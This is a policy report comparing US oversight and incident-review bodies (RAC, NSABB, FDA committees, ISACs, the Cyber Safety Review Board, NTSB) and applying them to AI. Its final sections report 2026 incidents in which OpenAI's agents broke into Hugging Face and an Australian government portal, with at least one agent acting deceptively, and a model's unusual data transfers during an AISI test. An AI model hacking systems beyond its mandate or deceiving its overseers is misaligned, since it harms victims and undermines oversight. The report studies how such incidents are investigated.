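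In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Committee members had been uneasy about delivering the treatment directly to the liver, and the researchers had agreed to inject it into the bloodstream instead. The FDA later reversed that change and nobody told the committee, as Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported that year in *The Biotech Death of Jesse Gelsinger*. No one knows whether injecting it into the bloodstream would have saved him. NIH also found that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, despite its guidelines requiring them to.

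Oversight tightened after the death, but the case for a second national review weakened as gene therapy became more routine. In 2016, on the advice of the Institute of Medicine, NIH limited the RAC's reviews to protocols that raised exceptional concerns. The RAC reviewed three of the next 275 protocols, according to RAPS (2018), a professional association for regulatory specialists. Perhaps few trials needed a public review. But the new rules relied largely on local review boards to request one, and the boards may seldom have done so.

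In August 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA proposed ending these reviews altogether, and the change took effect in April 2019. NIH argued that the reviews duplicated other oversight and that the committee should return to its original role as a public forum on new biotechnologies. Under the new rules, NIH also stopped accepting safety reports from gene therapy trials (NIH, 2019).

James Wilson, who knew the work of the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) well and had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, agreed in *The RAC Retires after a Job Well Done* that it was the right time to retire the committee. *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (2018) objected that the committee rested on the principle that a new technology has to earn public trust through openness and expert debate. Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher, told the journalist Melinda Young that the FDA and local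 boards could handle individual trials, but that new kinds of risk still needed a public forum.

Young also reported that NIH would take its database of gene therapy trials offline. The database combined information from many trials, and neither a local board nor a public forum could replace it. Anyone planning to close a board as redundant should check what else depends on it.

NIH renamed the committee in 2019 and broadened its remit to cover emerging technologies. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the old guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and strengthens the safety committees at each institution, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). Most decisions about individual experiments would thus stay with local committees, which each see mainly their own institution's work.

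### The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise it on research that could help people do deliberate harm. NIH manages the board, whose members come from outside the government and include experts in biology, public health, law and security.

In late 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review two papers on how bird flu might spread among mammals. NIH had funded the work, and the researchers had already submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods. It had no power to censor the journals, but the government relayed its recommendation, and the editors held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists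 who needed them.

The officials did not find a workable one. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, some of it classified. It voted unanimously to publish one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the other, and both appeared in full within three months.

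Members who changed their votes could point to the new evidence and clearer manuscripts. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing the second paper, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they wanted by inviting speakers with an interest in publication and too few independent experts. NIH denied this. Because the board depended on the government for its agenda and briefings, outsiders could not easily tell whether the new evidence had persuaded members or they had heard only one side.

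The board also saw the papers very late, after the experiments were over and other scientists had heard about the results, so the only remaining choice was how much to publish. The government seemed to recognize this problem, since in March 2012 it told its agencies to start reviewing such research while they were funding it.

The board later worked mostly on general policy. In 2014 NIH replaced 11 of the board's long-serving members at once. The board's 2023 recommendations helped shape a stricter federal policy that the government issued in May 2024. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. His order made research agencies responsible for identifying dangerous projects and ending their funding, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The NSABB has never had a vote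 on individual grants, and its influence still depends on whether officials ask for its advice and how they use it.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA's drug advisory committees offer better evidence on influence, because they vote in public, usually before the agency decides. In 2023, Daval, Teng and colleagues compared votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's subsequent actions, which matched 88% of the votes. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that a committee had supported, but also about a third of those a committee had opposed.

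These figures measure how often the FDA and its committees agreed, not how much the committees influenced the FDA. A committee and the FDA's staff look at much the same evidence and would often reach the same answer separately. The FDA also chooses which drugs to bring to a committee, and it held fewer than half as many meetings in 2021 as in 2012. Its approval of a third of the drugs that committees rejected is more informative, because it shows that the agency can approve a drug without its advisers' support.

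In November 2020, ten of the 11 voting members of an FDA advisory committee voted against accepting a key trial as primary evidence that the drug aducanumab worked against Alzheimer's disease, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June on different grounds, and three committee members resigned. Because the vote was public, others could see that the FDA had gone against it and had a reason to question the approval. Congress investigated, Medicare restricted payment for the drug, and the manufacturer gave it up in 2024.

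The NSABB's votes on the bird-flu papers were also public, so publicity alone does not explain the difference. The FDA's committee voted before the drug was on sale and had seen detailed trial data, which the FDA can require from any company that wants approval.

### Conflicts of interest

Financial ties seem to affect how advisers vote. In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes on FDA drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review voted for it 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone voted for it 84% of the time. Members with ties to several competing companies did not show this bias.

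The study cannot prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire experts who already favor their products. The effect on outcomes may also be small. Peter Lurie and colleagues found in 2006 that at least one member had declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings they studied, but excluding the conflicted members would not have reversed the majority at any of them. A single conflicted vote is more likely to change the result on a board of five than on an FDA committee with a dozen voters.

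Some boards deliberately include industry. The National Biodefense Science Board, which is separate from the NSABB, reserves four of its 13 voting seats for the drug, biotechnology and device industries and four for academics. Members must disclose their finances, according to *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, published by ASPR, the federal office responsible for health emergencies. This arrangement may suit a board that gives general advice on preparedness, but it would be a poor one for judging a single company's product, because Pham-Kanter's results suggest that exclusive ties to that company matter most.

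Advisers also depend on the officials who appoint them. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends which vaccines Americans should get, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Axes Entire National Science Board; Democrats Slam 'Stupid' Decision* (2026) reports that a federal judge later found the dismissals improper. In April 2026 the administration fired the whole National Science Board, which helps govern the National Science Foundation, even though Congress had created the board by statute.

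## Cybersecurity information-sharing centers

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organization that companies in one industry use to warn one another about security threats. ISACs have less time to weigh evidence than a medical board, which can take weeks to review a drug. A warning about a computer attack may be useless within days because attackers keep moving to new servers, so ISAC staff often have to send it out before anyone fully understands the attack.

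The centers originated in a US presidential directive of May 1998. Private companies owned much of the country's critical infrastructure, such as banks and telephone networks, so they often saw attacks that the government did not. Under the directive, officials were to encourage these companies to set up private centers, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn describe in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). Members would tell one another about breaches and how to prevent them, and the government would pass on what its own agencies had seen. Finance, health care, retail and state and local government now have centers. A US official discussed plans for an AI-ISAC in February 2026, according to CyberScoop.

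### From one bank's report to another bank's filter

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email attachment, and the bank's security staff notice the file trying to contact an unfamiliar server. They block the server's address and send a report to the financial industry's center, FS-ISAC. The report contains the address, a digital fingerprint of the file and the text of the email.

Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, software then checks that the report comes from a member, extracts the technical traces of the attack (the address and the fingerprint) and looks for them in earlier reports and outside databases. Analysts assess the report and issue an alert. The alert names the bank only if the bank has explicitly agreed.

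Each alert has a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label that shows how widely recipients may share it. The current version of the protocol comes from FIRST (2022), an association of teams that respond to computer attacks.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the original recipients |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know (AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients) |
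| GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

FS-ISAC treats a report as AMBER unless the member chooses another label. Secrecy matters because an attacker who learns that banks are blocking one server will switch to another. The Traffic Light Protocol is not legally binding, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) points out, but FS-ISAC's members agree by contract to follow it. They must keep AMBER and RED information secret even after they leave.

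The center also sends out the technical traces in machine-readable form. The records are written in STIX, a standard language for describing threats, so every member's software can distinguish the server's address from the file's fingerprint. Members' computers fetch the records using another standard, TAXII. A second bank's filter can therefore block the address before anyone there has read the alert.

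Sharing works because a bank can use another bank's threat report without knowing how that bank's systems work, or even which bank it was. Some threats to AI systems are similar. If criminals used a particular prompt to get past one model's safeguards, other developers could search their logs for it. An agent's escape from a test would be harder to describe in a short technical record.

An ISAC is a much looser federated exchange than the FDA's Sentinel System, because each bank chooses which extracts of its data to send to FS-ISAC. The center can tell members that three banks have reported a suspicious server, but not how many others looked for it and found nothing.

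### Fees, staff and ties to government

ISACs usually charge larger companies more. Health-ISAC, the health industry's center, gives all members the same benefits but charges $2,400 a year for organizations with revenue below $100 million and $95,000 for those with $100 billion or more. Fees at the retail industry's center range from $550 to $44,000, according to RH-ISAC's *Become a Member*.

FS-ISAC has seven membership tiers, and larger members get more services for their fees. According to FS-ISAC's *Join our Community*, the lowest tier includes four licenses for the alert system and the highest includes unlimited licenses. Only members in the top four tiers can send their security chiefs to a confidential monthly meeting. Those in the bottom three must pay extra for the automated feed, although small banks probably have the fewest staff to read alerts and block addresses by hand. The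 smallest American banks and credit unions can also sign up to receive only critical warnings.

The fees help pay for analysts and other staff. The center for state and local governments, for example, runs an operations room 24 hours a day.

FS-ISAC keeps financial regulators out of its channels, except for staff who need the warnings to protect the regulator's own computers. It works more closely with cybersecurity agencies. Two of its staff act as liaisons to CISA and two to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so that official warnings reach members quickly. FS-ISAC can also pass information to the agencies, but only with the permission of the member that supplied it and without naming that member.

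If a court orders someone to disclose a member's confidential information, the confidentiality rules require only a reasonable effort to warn FS-ISAC and the affected companies so they can contest the order.

### Why companies hold back

A bank benefits from other banks' warnings whether or not it sends any of its own. Gordon and colleagues studied this free-rider problem with a model of two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and what share of its findings to pass on. In the simplest version, a firm's risk of a breach depends on its total protection:

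protection = own spending + (share of findings the other firm passes on × the other firm's spending)

Each firm adds protection until another dollar of spending would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. Say that both firms reach that point at $12 million, and that each can share either half of its findings or nothing. The model then gives this spending, in millions of dollars:

| | Firm B shares half | Firm B shares nothing |
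|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares half** | A spends 8, B spends 8 | A spends 12, B spends 6 |
| **Firm A shares nothing** | A spends 6, B spends 12 | A spends 12, B spends 12 |

Both firms have $12 million worth of protection in every cell, so each prefers to spend less. When both share, each spends $8 million and gets the equivalent of $4 million from the other. If A stops sharing but B continues, B has to raise its spending to $12 million. A still receives half of B's findings, so it needs to spend only $6 million.

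If B shares nothing, A spends 12 whether or not it shares. But sharing takes staff time and may embarrass a company or get it sued. If this costs a firm just $1 million, A always does better by withholding. It pays 6 instead of 9 if B shares, and 12 instead of 13 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both withhold and pay 12, even though each would pay only 9 if both shared. Gordon and colleagues likewise concluded that, without extra incentives, the only stable outcome is for neither firm to share.

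In the model, a breach at one firm does not affect the other's profits. In reality, a breach may send customers to a competitor, which gives the competitor even less reason to help, or it may frighten customers away from the whole industry, which gives every firm more reason to share.

Sharing doesn't always make a firm more secure, because the firm may rely on others' findings and do less itself. In one of the researchers' numerical examples, a firm that receives information spends less on security, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more on security than it loses from the added risk, but society might not benefit if the breach mainly harms other people. An AI developer with access to its competitors' test results might similarly do less testing of its own.

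### What makes sharing worthwhile

Firms that deal with each other year after year have more reason to share. Suppose B shares every year until A withholds something, then never shares again. Counting the $1 million cost of sharing, A saves $3 million in the year it withholds but pays $3 million more in every later year. Withholding is then worthwhile only if A cares less than half as much about next year's costs as about this year's, or expects the arrangement to end soon.

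For this to work, B must be able to tell that A has withheld something. Removing members' names from reports makes that harder. FS-ISAC partly solves this problem because its staff know who sent each report, though other members do not. When members apply to join the committee that sets their region's threat level, the center considers how much they have shared. It can reward a bank for contributing without telling competitors what the bank reported.

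Small groups make it easier to notice who never contributes. FS-ISAC has separate groups for insurers, payment companies and others, and a member can restrict a report marked RED to particular recipients. There are so few frontier AI developers that each could probably tell if another was receiving reports without sharing any.

Paid analysts also make sharing easier, since a bank can send in raw material and the center's staff will check it and turn it into an alert. Members that never report still help pay for this work through their fees.

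Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each firm for the other's losses from breaches, minus a fixed rebate, so that a firm would bear the cost of withholding a useful warning. But the center would have to measure every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, which would be very difficult. The researchers also suggested regulation, subsidized insurance and subsidies for firms that share more. They warned that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

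### The government's automated feed

Early participation in the centers was low. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% notified nobody.

More recent figures are available for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA started in 2016. It passes threat records in STIX format among federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed the service in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

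| Year | Participants | Records shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of records depended mostly on one or two large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million records stopped taking part, and recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity company joined and contributed 89% of the records available to all participants. The service had lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, but a reader who looked only at the last column might think it was nearly as healthy at the end of that period as at the start.

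The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. CISA officials pointed to other problems, including that many security products did not properly support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so users could not easily load the records into their own defenses. They also said that users had trouble finding the records that mattered to their industry, and that some federal agencies preferred to share only with one another. CISA has since added a score to each record to help users decide which ones to act on.

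The service already had free access, a standard format and legal protection, so these complaints suggest that someone also has to sort and check the information for a particular industry, as an ISAC's analysts do. But poor recruitment may explain some of the decline, and nobody has tested the two approaches side by side.

The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those interviewed found the feed useful, but satisfied users may be overrepresented. Neither their answers nor the number of records shows how many attacks the feed prevented.

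Running the service costs about $1 million a month. In 2024, that came to roughly $114,000 per participant, more than Health-ISAC charges its largest members. But some participants are ISACs that can pass the warnings on, so the cost per organization reached is probably lower.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against sharing information about threats because they feared lawsuits and antitrust cases. The danger may not have been real, but the fear was enough to stop much of the sharing, according to Lawfare. Congress responded with a law that protects companies in several ways, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describe:

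- nobody can sue a company for sharing threat information in the way the law allows;
- sharing this information with competitors does not violate antitrust law;
- the public cannot obtain the information from the government through records requests;
- regulators face limits on using information that a company has shared with the government to take action against it;
- a company that shares information with the government does not give up its trade secrets or the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

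In return, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

The protection covers sharing. It also covers companies when they monitor their systems, but not when they operate defensive measures, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). If a bank loses its customers' data, the act does not stop the customers from suing over the breach itself. The protection is therefore narrower in some ways than the privilege for hospitals' error reports, which keeps a hospital's own analysis of a mistake out of court.

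The antitrust protection is similarly limited, since it lets competitors exchange threat information but would not necessarily let them agree to delay a product. FS-ISAC's rules forbid members from discussing prices or business plans, and forbid the center from recommending for or against a supplier. Frontier AI developers would probably need separate legal protection to agree that none of them would release a certain kind of agent until they had fixed a shared flaw.

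The act does not mention AI. It would probably have protected OpenAI for sharing, after the Hugging Face break-in, the commands and internet addresses that its agents used. It is less clear that it would have protected an explanation of how OpenAI's training had led the agents to behave that way. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the act's existing definitions arguably cover much of what is needed for AI. But he would like Congress to update them to include, for example, "distillation attacks", in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy.

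### Two lapses and another deadline

The law's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies could still share information during the lapses, but without the act's protections.

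Congress has since renewed the law only for short periods, most recently until December 11, 2026. According to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026), a spending bill that House members introduced on December 8 would extend it again.

Both parties and the Trump administration support a longer renewal. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for ten years, and 35 business groups have asked Congress to adopt that provision, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He also wants the law to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats will control the Senate in 2027, and Paul's likely successor as chair, Maggie Hassan, has sponsored a ten-year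 extension.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. This is one person's impression, and the lapses were short. Companies may have carried on because they expected Congress to restore the law, in which case their behavior is weak evidence of what would happen if it expired for good. A new AI exchange would consist entirely of newcomers, so this uncertainty might hurt it more than an established ISAC.

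In November 2026, GAO reported that experts considered uncertainty about liability a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. GAO included long-term liability protection among its 16 policy options.

### Lost funding and a council without legal protection

MS-ISAC, the states' center, also serves cities, schools and public hospitals. Federal money had paid for most of its basic services, but the government canceled part of the funding in March 2025 and ended the rest on September 30, the day the 2015 act expired. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, temporarily paid for the canceled services itself, then began charging for membership, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*.

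Governments that don't pay still get some information, but often late. They can read finished threat reports about two weeks after members do, and security advisories usually within 72 hours. The free automated feed contains only traces from public sources or ones the center no longer sees in members' cases. A small town that cannot afford the fee may therefore learn about an attack after it has happened there. The center may also lose that town's reports, which could have warned others.

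The Department of Homeland Security used to run the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where companies and government officials could discuss threats in private. The department dismantled the council in 2025 and announced a replacement in mid-2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of ANCHOR-CI council. They cover individual sectors, problems that affect several sectors, industries that do not fit the usual sectors, and regions. The councils advise the Department of Homeland Security through CISA. Their initial term is two years, which the secretary can extend.

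The old council gave participants liability protection, so executives could discuss incidents with less fear of antitrust cases or regulators. ANCHOR-CI's founding document omits this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had relied on it to talk candidly about their weaknesses. While the 2015 act remains in force, a hospital can still safely share the address of a hostile server. It has less protection if its executives tell a council that the hospital could not keep treating patients after an attack, even though officials would need that information to plan for an attack.

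## The US Cyber Safety Review Board and independent accident investigation

An information-sharing center can tell companies which server to block, but it does not normally establish why an attack succeeded. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) to do that, modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has investigated plane crashes since 1967. The CSRB completed three reviews before a new administration dismissed its members.

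### How the accident board works

By law the NTSB must find the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. It also investigates certain accidents in other kinds of transportation, including catastrophic ones and those that involve "problems of a recurring character", as Homendy told Congress.

The board began inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticize the department freely. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board cannot fine anyone or write safety rules, so it has no regulations of its own to defend.

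NTSB investigators can subpoena witnesses and records, but they also need help from the companies involved. The people who designed an airliner's engine, for example, know it better than anyone at the board. If the engine fails, the board can admit the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union as "parties", which send technical staff to work under the lead investigator. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they need the board's approval to release information about the investigation. They can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

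In April 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after the company publicized details of the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The board did not need Tesla's consent to investigate, so it continued and published its report in 2020.

The companies that supply experts under this arrangement are often the ones that victims' families will sue. The research organization RAND warned in a 2000 review that this could compromise investigations, and recommended that the board use more outside experts.

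Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Courts can admit the investigators' factual material, such as flight recorder readings, but not the board's analysis or its finding of probable cause. The hospital privilege allows a frank analysis by keeping it confidential, whereas the NTSB publishes its analysis, so a plaintiff's lawyer can read it but has to prove the case with other evidence.

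The NTSB says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce them, but the board itself judges which responses count as adoption, and it may avoid recommending changes that have no chance of being accepted. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation it receives in writing within 90 days, but it can refuse.

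The rate also doesn't measure how quickly recommendations are carried out. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems that could stop a train before a crash. Congress required them on major lines in 2008, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020.

The NTSB (2026) said it helped House members draft a bill to carry out its recommendations after the 2025 midair collision. In July 2026 its chair was still urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

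### The cyber board's three reviews

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in February 2022 with 15 part-time members. They were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and experts from companies and other private organizations. The board had "a direct path" to the homeland security secretary and the president, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, but it had no subpoena power.

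The board also did not control its agenda. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered federal agencies' networks through a software supplier's updates. Officials assigned it a different subject, and ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had never examined SolarWinds.

The first review, published in July 2022, concerned a flaw in Log4j, a free component built into a vast number of programs. The board concluded that vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. The second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers. The group had broken into large companies with simple tricks, such as persuading phone companies to transfer an employee's number to them. Neither review focused on the failings of one powerful company.

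The board's third review examined a mid-2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read email at 22 organizations, including messages in the US commerce secretary's account. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 that let them forge logins. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs for which Microsoft charged extra.

In its report of April 2024, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture, as Lawfare recounts. The board also established that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and later found that it lacked the evidence to support it. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Two months after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress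 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board identified.

The board had no subpoena power, yet it investigated Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, and published a harsh report. Microsoft had unusual reasons to cooperate, because the US government was both a victim of the intrusion and a major customer. A company with less federal business might have refused. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

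### Competitors on the board

Critics of the FDA's committees worry mainly about members with ties to the company under review, but members of the cyber board could also have ties to that company's competitors. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud services, and she recused herself from the Microsoft review. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 still criticized the board's reliance on part-time members with jobs in the industry, and some wanted full-time investigators.

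Recusal works when a board has other members who know the subject. It would work less well for frontier AI, where many of the people with direct experience of training the most capable models work for a handful of rival companies or own shares in them. The accident board's approach seems better suited to AI. Companies' engineers join its investigations as parties, so they can explain the technology but have no vote on the conclusions.

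### The dismissals of January 2025

Immediately after taking office in January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the cyber board. The board was partway through its fourth review, on Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had penetrated at least nine US telecommunications companies. The acting homeland security secretary said members could reapply, according to SC Media's *Trump’s disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire*.

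CyberScoop's *Removal of Cyber Safety Review Board members sparks alarm from cyber pros* reported that some cybersecurity professionals, but not all, objected to the removals. Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, feared that the president would fill the board with loyalists. At a House hearing, former acting national cyber director Kemba Walden again asked Congress to establish the board by law and make it independent of DHS, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

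Later that year, four Democratic senators asked DHS to restore the board so that it could finish the Salt Typhoon review (The Record, *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*). The administration kept the executive order that had created the board, so it could still revive the board, but Lawfare noted that the administration had not appointed new members.

A statute would have only partly protected the members. In May 2025 President Trump also removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The NTSB still had other members, a permanent staff and a legal duty to finish its work on the midair collision, and it did. The cyber board had no comparable staff to complete the Salt Typhoon review without its members.

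### How investigators got access to AI incidents in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no standing body had a duty to investigate. According to OpenAI (2026), the company ran its own review with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior.

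Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report's opening, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted, they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient.

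They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could talk to staff. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, called this "an excellent precedent" but also set out what the agreement excluded:

- related events in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
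- the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

METR could not run experiments on the main model involved either. OpenAI had shut the model down and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what would have made the model behave differently.

OpenAI could also redact the report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. The researchers did not see OpenAI's separate 37-page report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that both reports appeared on the same day.

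METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the AI models that METR used to read the transcripts, a use METR valued at about $400,000. The researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). Most of the analysis used a model that had played a minor part in the incident. In at least one case, the researchers had to correct the AI's write-up because it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

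*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was confined to one week of the agents' behavior, so its investigators could not have faulted OpenAI's managers as the NTSB could fault the FAA's for the midair collision. This choice of questions is a stronger objection to the work's independence than one raised by a reader commenting on LessWrong's copy, who argued that nobody should call it independent because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That argument goes too far, since the 91-page report contained plenty that was embarrassing to OpenAI.

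The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident a week later, changed its testing procedures and began examining the incident from security and alignment perspectives, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

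In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, about the role of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI didn't need anyone's permission to see the logs, because it had run the test. It could also replay the scenario with the model, which METR had been unable to do. But AISI had designed the test itself, with internet access on and some safety filters off, so it had a reason to be gentle about its own mistakes. And since it does not train Claude, it would need Anthropic's help to trace the behavior to training. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month.

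The four investigations compare as follows:

| Event | Investigator | Who chose the subject | Basis for getting evidence | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 midair collision | NTSB | Congress, by statute | Subpoena power | Almost 13 months after the collision |
| 2023 Microsoft intrusion | Cyber Safety Review Board | DHS | Voluntary cooperation | Almost 8 months after DHS announced the review |
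| Hugging Face break-in | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Agreement with OpenAI | 4 weeks after OpenAI announced the assessment |
| UK test incident | AISI | AISI | Its own records | 12 weeks after AISI detected the incident |

METR's speed was valuable because developers may replace a model before a year-long investigation ends. But a permanent board can issue recommendations before its final report. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route within six weeks of the midair collision.

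### Proposals for an AI investigation board

CSET had already proposed an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how training and deployment had led to the most serious ones. It wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

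In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a design that closely follows the NTSB's. The board would have five Senate-confirmed members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses. It would employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and would not assign legal fault.

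Markey argued that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures, and a case Johnson reports supports him. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, did not tell his government until September 10, when it emailed a general inbox. However, the bill's reviews would focus on AI-led attacks that affect US federal systems or critical infrastructure. The Australian portal is neither, and Hugging Face might not qualify as critical infrastructure. Congress could avoid such gaps by copying the NTSB's power to investigate recurring problems, whoever the victim is.

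A bipartisan bill followed in November. It would create a cyber and AI review board and add safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements to give four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, continuing access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Assessors who already know a company's systems could start work sooner after an incident, but they would still need the company's permission, as METR did in August.

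Investigators also need evidence to be preserved. A bipartisan House bill would require companies to report certain incidents to DHS and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI says it encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face incident, so a board with subpoena power might still be able to examine it under secure conditions. If a developer deleted such a model, investigators would have only the transcripts.

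## AI incident databases and exchanges between developers and governments

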